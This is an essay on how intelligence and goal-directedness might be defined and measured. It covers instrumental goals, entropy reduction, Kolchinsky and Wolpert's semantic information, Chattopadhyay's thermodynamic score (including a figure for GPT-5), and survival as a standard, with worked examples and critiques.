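If instrumental goals reveal intelligence, they could also be used to define it. One proposal is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy. This avoids a weakness of scores based on one fixed goal. A score based on making staples, for example, would wrongly give a low rating to a machine that fills the world with paperclips. A machine whose goal was to make staples would harness energy in much the same way, so both would score well under the proposal. An agent that uses good methods but has bad luck can also still count as intelligent, because the definition is based on what it tends to achieve.

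The proposal also connects the two families of definitions. The philosopher Nick Land describes intelligence as guiding behaviour to produce local extropy, which roughly means order, and says that it shows in avoiding probable outcomes. An agent pursuing a very specific and improbable outcome will usually need energy, materials and time. So, at least for demanding goals, producing order and achieving instrumental goals should tend to go together. But an agent can produce order without achieving instrumental goals when the order is easy to produce, or when producing it uses up everything the agent has.

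Once intelligence is defined separately from goals, an observer can try to find an agent's final goal by comparing the agent with others that are equally intelligent. The paperclip machine and the staple machine behave alike for a long time and then manufacture different things. Whatever an agent does differently from equally intelligent agents may be its final goal. This comparison could help an observer find a mouse's final goals, since the mouse's brain may not contain a list of them.

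But goals can't always be separated neatly from intelligence. An agent that wants to die as fast as possible, or one that is very impatient, will acquire few resources however clever it is, so both would count as unintelligent under the definition. A commenter objected that acquiring resources matters only over many turns, while someone can also show intelligence in a single turn, for instance by answering a mathematical question. On this view, achieving instrumental goals is a sign of intelligence and not what intelligence consists of. That seems more plausible, especially since the cart would score well under the definition just by keeping its options open.

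### Bottle caps

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to illustrate why good results don't show that anything is optimizing. A cap keeps water in a bottle, which very few arrangements of the same plastic would do, and it keeps working when someone tilts or shakes the bottle. It scores well if judged by results alone, but it would be strange to say that the cap is optimizing anything.

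Yudkowsky's second condition rules out the cap, because "the cap blocks the opening" is a shorter description than any that mentions a goal. A liver is a harder case because it keeps its owner alive, and living people earn more money, so a working liver raises its owner's bank balance. An observer who compared people with and without working livers might conclude that livers aim at wealth. The observer could test this by interfering with the supposed goal. If an employer cuts the owner's salary, the liver does nothing to make up for it. But if the owner drinks a lot of alcohol, the liver breaks it down, so a goal that involves removing poisons fits the liver's behaviour better.

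The cap also shows that a result may be evidence of optimization that happened elsewhere. Engineers chose its shape after trying others, and most of the credit presumably belongs to them. An observer who sees only the bottle cannot tell how many shapes they tried.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Two formal measures turn the intentional stance into a calculation. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and watches a beetle walk around a stone to reach a lamp. If this path had a probability of 1/16 under the device hypothesis and 1/4 under the agent hypothesis, the odds are now four to one that the beetle is better described as an agent. This method also considers a mechanical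 explanation, and it is close to Yudkowsky's criterion if longer hypotheses start with lower probabilities.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose the cart can push left or right at each step, and exactly one of these pushes helps to keep the pole up. A random guess gives each push a probability of 1/2. If the cart makes the helpful push 90% of the time, and the observer gives that push a probability of 0.9, assuming the goal improves the prediction by an average of 0.53 bits per push. The improvement would be 1 bit per push if the cart always made the helpful push, and zero if it pushed at random.

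This measure compares the pushes with random choice, so it doesn't test whether a simple mechanical rule would predict them equally well. If the observer treated each toss of the always-heads coin as a choice and allowed a preference for heads, the coin would score the full bit every time. The observer can avoid this by limiting what a goal can be about, for instance to the angle of the pole and not the pushes themselves. The formula doesn't supply that limit, so the observer has to judge what could count as a goal.

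### Goals that matter to the system

All these tests rely on an observer to decide whether a system has a goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for a basis for goals in the system itself. They start from the fact that living things have to maintain themselves, so they can get something wrong. In their account, a goal is a temporary attractor, a state towards which an organism's sensing and moving converge for a while. Chains of means and ends connect that state to maintaining the whole organism. A hungry rat swimming through a flooded maze fits this account well.

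On this account, the torpedo from 1943 seems to have no goal of its own, since its course corrections lead to its own destruction. The cart doesn't have one either, because nothing happens to it when the pole falls, which fits the common feeling that the cart doesn't care. The account has more trouble with a parent who dies saving a child, because the act is clearly goal-directed but ends the parent's self-maintenance. It would have to treat that goal as an offshoot of habits that normally keep people alive, and it isn't obvious that the parent's purpose depends on any such history.

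## Separating intelligent order from crystals and storms

An account based on self-maintenance might also help the entropy-reduction view. The main problem with that view is that many things create or keep order without being intelligent. Ponds freeze, salt crystals grow as seawater dries, candle flames hold their shape for hours, and a hurricane can keep its spiral for a week or more.

If intelligence were the amount of entropy removed, a gram of freezing water would be far more intelligent than a chess grandmaster. The water loses entropy equal to about 1.3 × 10²³ bits as it freezes. A player who chooses one of 30 legal moves 40 times in a game narrows the possibilities by only 196 bits.

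The blog post *Entropy and intelligence* describes an experiment with a box of brass and glass spheres of equal size, in which the brass ones are heavier. Depending on how hard and fast someone shakes the box, and on how dense the gas inside is, the brass ends up on top, the glass ends up on top, the spheres mix, or they form stripes. So shaking can produce whichever arrangement you consider most orderly.

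A defender of the entropy view can reply, as Kovach does, that lowering entropy is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. The definition then needs another condition that excludes ice and hurricanes without reintroducing the goal it was meant to avoid.

### Information that a system needs to last

A system carries information about its surroundings whenever knowing the system's state would help someone predict the state of those surroundings. Much of this information makes no difference to the system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call information "semantic", or meaningful, only if the system needs it to continue existing.

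Their test is to scramble the information and see whether the system still lasts. If we swap rocks between fields, they will be about as intact a year later as if we had left them alone. Similarly, a freezing pond's water would freeze in any equally cold valley. If we swap hurricanes between places that all have warm water and cool air, they will be much the same an hour later. But if we move birds that remember where they have hidden food to random places, they will be more likely to die within a year, because their memories no longer match the forest.

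Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system exists by its viability, the negative of its Shannon entropy after a chosen time. The value of the information is the system's viability minus the viability it would have if the information were scrambled. To find how much of the information is meaningful, they scramble as much of it as they can without lowering the viability and count the bits that are left.

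For example, they simulate an agent that starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food. This is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat food within one step of it, so it only needs to know whether the food is in one of the three nearest locations, at the far left or at the far right, which takes 1.37 bits. If it knew nothing, it would often starve and enter a high-entropy "death" state, and its entropy after five steps would be 22.1 bits higher. Each bit it starts with therefore lowers its later entropy by about 9.5 bits on average.

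Information can save far more energy than it takes to acquire. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one. Finding out which place requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Guessing loses half a million joules on average.

The test gives the expected answers for rocks, hurricanes and birds, but the result depends on which surroundings we include in the swap. Suppose half of a set of boxes are freezers containing ice and the other half are cupboards containing salt. You can tell from the crystal whether its box is cold, which is one bit of information. If we shuffle the crystals among the boxes, half the ice ends up in cupboards and melts, so the formula counts that bit as meaningful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure avoids this result by including only information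 that a system takes in over time, as a bacterium does when it senses the direction of food. The crystals take in no new information, so they score zero.

Low entropy is also a flawed measure of existence, because a dead organism can have low entropy too. A fish that freezes solid has less entropy than it had when it was swimming. High entropy is a more reliable sign of death, since very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is 1 in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so an organism with high entropy is almost certainly dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that low entropy doesn't guarantee viability. One could use the probability of being alive instead, but that requires specifying which states count as alive, which they consider extremely hard even for *E. coli*.

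They also acknowledge that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They defend it by saying that it applies to every physical system, unlike most goals, and that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else. This makes survival a very general instrumental goal, but it is still a goal.

Their paper is about meaning and agency, and they don't offer the measure as a definition of intelligence. The measure distinguishes a bacterium from a storm, but it wasn't designed to quantify how much more intelligent a physicist is than a bacterium.

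### Rare but valid futures

In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Ishanu Chattopadhyay excludes ice by comparing what a system brings about with what would have happened anyway. The score is the relative rise in the probability of a set of futures V:

I = (P(V) − P₀(V)) / P₀(V)

P₀(V) is the baseline, the probability of those futures under passive dynamics, and P(V) is their probability when the system acts. The futures must be rare under the baseline, so that reaching them is hard, and valid, so that random noise scores nothing. A system that raises the probability of such a set from 0.001 to 0.5 scores 0.499/0.001, or 499, out of a possible 999. If the baseline were 0.5, even a system that made the result certain would score only 1.

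A pond freezes on a frosty night without any help, so P(V) equals P₀(V) and the pond scores zero. Chattopadhyay says that passive matter has this score "by construction", but the pond gets it only because the baseline includes the cold air. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a speck of dust gives the ice something to form on. Suppose a drop has a 0.001 chance of freezing in the next minute without the speck and a 0.999 chance with it. If the baseline is the drop alone, the speck scores 998, twice as much as the system in the first example. Calling ice invalid would prevent this, but for physical systems Chattopadhyay takes "valid" to mean physically possible, so ice counts as valid.

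#### The need for a simulation

Chattopadhyay argues that a high score requires an accurate internal simulation, in which the system represents the world and its own possible actions. The simulation picks out some futures as possible targets. Its fidelity, Φ, is the share of the rare valid futures that it picks out, weighted by their baseline probabilities. If the system can make any future at most α times as likely, then

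I ≤ (α − 1)Φ

With α at 500, a Φ of 0.2 limits the score to at most 99.8, and a score of 499 requires a Φ of 1. A second theorem gives a lower bound. If the system has a plan that makes every target it correctly picks out at least 500 times as likely, a Φ of 0.9 guarantees a score of at least 449.

The speck of dust has no simulation, yet it scores 998. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a system never raises the probability of a valid future that its simulation misses. That assumption is reasonable for a planner but false for the speck. The theorems also concern the scores a system could achieve inside its own simulation, which Chattopadhyay calls its intelligence potential, so a high score in the outside world doesn't show that a system simulates anything.

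#### From passive matter to language models

Chattopadhyay calculates scores for very different systems, including GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 |
| Simple controller with a fixed response | 1 to 99 |
| Controller that acts in seven to ten stages | 127 to 1,023 |
| GPT-5 writing sentences | 6.25 × 10¹³ |
| Expert human writing sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
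| Maxwell's demon lowering a gas's entropy by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |

Most of these scores come from assumptions rather than measurements. The controllers' scores, for instance, are based on assuming that one kind of controller makes its target 2 to 100 times as likely and that the other doubles the probability at each stage.

For the human score, Chattopadhyay starts from an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of about 3 to 20 words. He supposes that 10 million of them are exemplary, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A random interpretable sentence then has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being exemplary. He assumes that an expert writer who sets out to produce such a sentence always succeeds, which gives a score of 5 × 10¹⁴.

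To get GPT-5's score, Chattopadhyay compares the entropy of its prose, 0.74 bits per character, with that of books from Project Gutenberg, 0.77 bits. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so he estimates that GPT-5 is one-eighth as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence. Nobody judged the quality of GPT-5's sentences. The same calculation would also badly overrate random typing. Someone who hits the 26 letter keys and the space bar at random produces 4.75 bits per character, which would make them about 2³⁹⁸ times as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence. Chattopadhyay warns that higher entropy doesn't mean a higher score, because a model set to write more randomly may produce nonsense. The comparison between GPT-5 and human writers is therefore very weak evidence about either.

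The demon does one repetitive job, but it gets an enormous score because it acts on so many molecules that the result is astronomically unlikely. Scores for gases and sentences may share a scale without being usefully comparable.

#### What counts as valid

The faulty shuffling machine, which puts every deck in the same order, shows how strongly a score depends on the validity criterion. A thorough shuffle would produce that order with a probability of 1/52!. If every physically possible order is valid, the machine scores about 8 × 10⁶⁷, far above the expert writer's score. If a result is valid only when players cannot predict it, the machine never produces a valid result and scores −1, the lowest possible.

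Chattopadhyay says that having to choose a baseline and a validity criterion is not a defect, because these choices give the measurement its meaning. That seems fair for the baseline, since optimization power needs one too. But a validity criterion divides outcomes into those that count and those that don't, which amounts to a preference ordering with two ranks. Chattopadhyay's criterion for sentences includes literary force, originality and memorability, so it is clearly a view about which sentences are worth writing.

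### Useful structure

Djordjevic looks inside the system instead. He measures the useful internal structure that his definition requires with this formula:

C = I(M; Z | H)

M is the system's internal state, Z is the part of the future that matters, and H is what the system has observed so far. C is therefore the number of bits of information about Z that M adds to H. A tree's rings, for example, record past droughts. Climate scientists find the record useful, but it would count as useful structure for the tree only if it helped the tree cope with the next drought.

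He illustrates this with three agents. In each round, an agent observes two random bits. One bit determines which action will keep the agent viable, and the other is irrelevant. The rule learner stores only the relevant bit, the lookup table stores both, and the noise memoriser stores only the irrelevant one. Djordjevic calculates the least energy each agent would waste over eight rounds of training, in units of the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. He also tests how often the agents remain viable in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail.

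| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy wasted | Accuracy in training | Success in varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 100% | 54% |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 50% | 0% |

The lookup table would rank first by stored information and tie with the rule learner on training accuracy. Counting useful bits excludes the noise memoriser but also doesn't separate the lookup table from the rule learner. Only energy use and performance in varied environments distinguish them. Djordjevic therefore recommends reporting useful structure, breadth of success and efficiency separately, without combining them into one score.

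If the other bit determines which action is safe instead, the noise memoriser has one useful bit and the rule learner has none, although neither agent's memory nor its entropy has changed. The ranking therefore depends on which bit matters, and nothing in the agents determines that.

Physics may supply part of the answer. Djordjevic cites a result by Susanne Still and colleagues that each bit a system stores about its past wastes at least the Landauer minimum of energy if it doesn't help to predict what comes next. This gives a reason, independent of anyone's goals, to discard useless records. But it doesn't distinguish relevant predictions from irrelevant ones. A device that perfectly predicts the flickering of a faulty lamp wastes nothing in this sense, and Djordjevic agrees that tracking irrelevant changes isn't intelligence.

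He acknowledges that physics alone doesn't determine what counts as staying viable or reaching a goal, so whoever uses his measure has to supply that standard. For an organism it may be survival, while for an artificial system it may be a goal or safety limit that people specify. He thinks every definition of intelligence needs such a standard, and that his at least makes it explicit. He proposes testing the measure's value by checking whether useful bits predict success in new situations better than a system's size or energy use does.

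### Energy as a cost

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two other measures, both in bits per joule. The first is how much new structure a system learns about a specified part of its environment for each joule it uses. The second is the system's empowerment (its possible influence on what it later senses) per joule.

The results depend on which energy use is counted. A learner that has to reuse its memory must erase old records, and at room temperature Landauer's principle limits it to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. If someone else supplies blank memory and the energy to prepare it, the learner can seem to do better, as Maxwell's demon does before its memory fills up. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state their accounting rules, and say that the numbers are relative to a benchmark, not universal.

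Djordjevic also describes Perrier's ratio, watts per intelligence, which divides a system's power use by a score for its behaviour. If two programs get the same score but one uses 10 watts and the other uses 40, the second program's ratio is four times as high. The score has to come from another definition of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's.

So these measures quantify the energy intelligence uses, but they don't define intelligence. They also wouldn't help someone who measured intelligence by the entropy removed. Water releases energy when it freezes, so accounting for energy would only raise the ice cube's score.

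### Reducing uncertainty to reach a goal

One can also accept that the definition needs a goal. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) combines the two views by describing intelligence as the resolution of uncertainty that produces a result or goal. It divides intelligence into solving (reducing uncertainty at each step) and planning (choosing a good sequence of steps).

In his simplest formula, a system's solving score is the average share of the available information that it gains at each step. Suppose a task has three steps with 2 bits available at each, and a system gains 2 bits, 1 bit and 1 bit. Its solving score U is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67. A fuller version also weights each step by how much it contributes to the goal. The planning score A compares the chosen route with the best one. He combines them as

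I = U(α + βA)

The weights α and β add up to 1 and set how much planning matters. If both weights are 0.5, every step contributes fully, and the planning score is 0.5, then the system's intelligence on this task is 0.67 × 0.75, or about 0.5. A system that solves nothing scores zero regardless of its planning score.

Hochberg places crystals and other physical systems at the bottom of a scale of intelligence that rises through artificial and biological systems to humans. He treats local reductions in entropy as the most basic form of intelligence, and writes that minerals settling into a lattice resolve uncertainty in a purely reactive way. He ranks physical systems lowest because they don't set goals, choose between routes or correct their mistakes. This scale is a reasonable way to avoid a sharp boundary. However, his formula can't score a crystal until someone names its goal, because U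 counts only information useful for that goal. An observer could follow Samengo and name the lattice as the goal, in which case the crystal would solve its one task perfectly.

In his account, goals can come from necessity, such as the need to survive, or from the system's own preferences. If every relevant goal came from necessity, a defender of the entropy-reduction view could say that nature had already determined the standard.

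### Survival as a standard that nobody chose

That defender's best reply is probably that the standard comes from the organism and not from an observer. Nobody has to decide that a bacterium should stay alive, since a bacterium that stops finding food soon falls apart and ceases to exist. Survival is also closely connected to entropy, because staying alive means staying within a very small set of possible states. So perhaps intelligence is the use of information to keep one's own entropy low.

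Even for humans, though, survival covers only part of what people call intelligence. If we scrambled a mathematician's knowledge of prime numbers, she might be just as likely to reach old age, unless she needed it for her job. The test would then classify this knowledge as meaningless to her. Hochberg suggests that games, art and leisure may be a kind of experiment that prepares people for future goals, so some of this knowledge might prove useful later. But it would be odd to wait for such a use before calling a difficult proof intelligent.

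#### The bee

A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because its barbed sting tears out of its body. The bee needs information about the bear's location to sting it. If we scrambled that information, more bees would miss and survive, so the information has negative value for the individual bee. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such cases "pathological" and give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The mutant's behavior is a mistake, but worker bees normally sting to defend their nest.

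A defender can treat the whole colony as the system. The same information then has a positive value, because it helps the colony survive even though it loses a few workers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers might choose the system boundary that gives the highest value, which would presumably favour the colony here. But individual survival and group survival are different standards, and the rule of picking the highest value is itself someone's choice.

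Evolution offers another way to explain the bee, since workers that defend the nest help their relatives to reproduce. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave evolution out because they want a measure that depends on what a system does now, not on its history. An exact copy of a food-hiding bird made in a laboratory would have no ancestors but would find the food just as well. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* proposes putting their measure back into an evolutionary framework. That might explain the bee better, but the standard could then become reproduction instead of survival. Nature seems to supply several standards, and they give different results for the bee.

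#### The chess computer

A chess computer doesn't maintain itself. If we connected it to the wrong board, it would play terrible moves but last just as long, so its information about the game has no survival value. By this standard, it is no more intelligent than the rock. Some people may accept this, since Chollet also denies that Deep Blue was intelligent, but his reason was that it couldn't acquire new skills. A machine that quickly learned any game and proved new theorems would still not count as intelligent by the survival standard if people supplied its electricity and repairs.

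Over a few years, good information does help a chess computer to last, because owners eventually scrap machines that play badly. But this is true only because the owners want to win. If they wanted a weak opponent for their children, they might scrap the machine for playing too well.

*A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* adapts Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method to synthetic cells. According to the paper, the cells that laboratories can build so far are not alive, so the test is whether they complete a predefined task rather than whether they survive. In its example, synthetic cells detect chemical signals from their surroundings and respond by making a toxin that kills cancer cells. Researchers can scramble the signals and measure how much of the information the cells need for this task. The calculation is similar to the one for the food-hiding birds, except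 that here people have chosen what counts as success.
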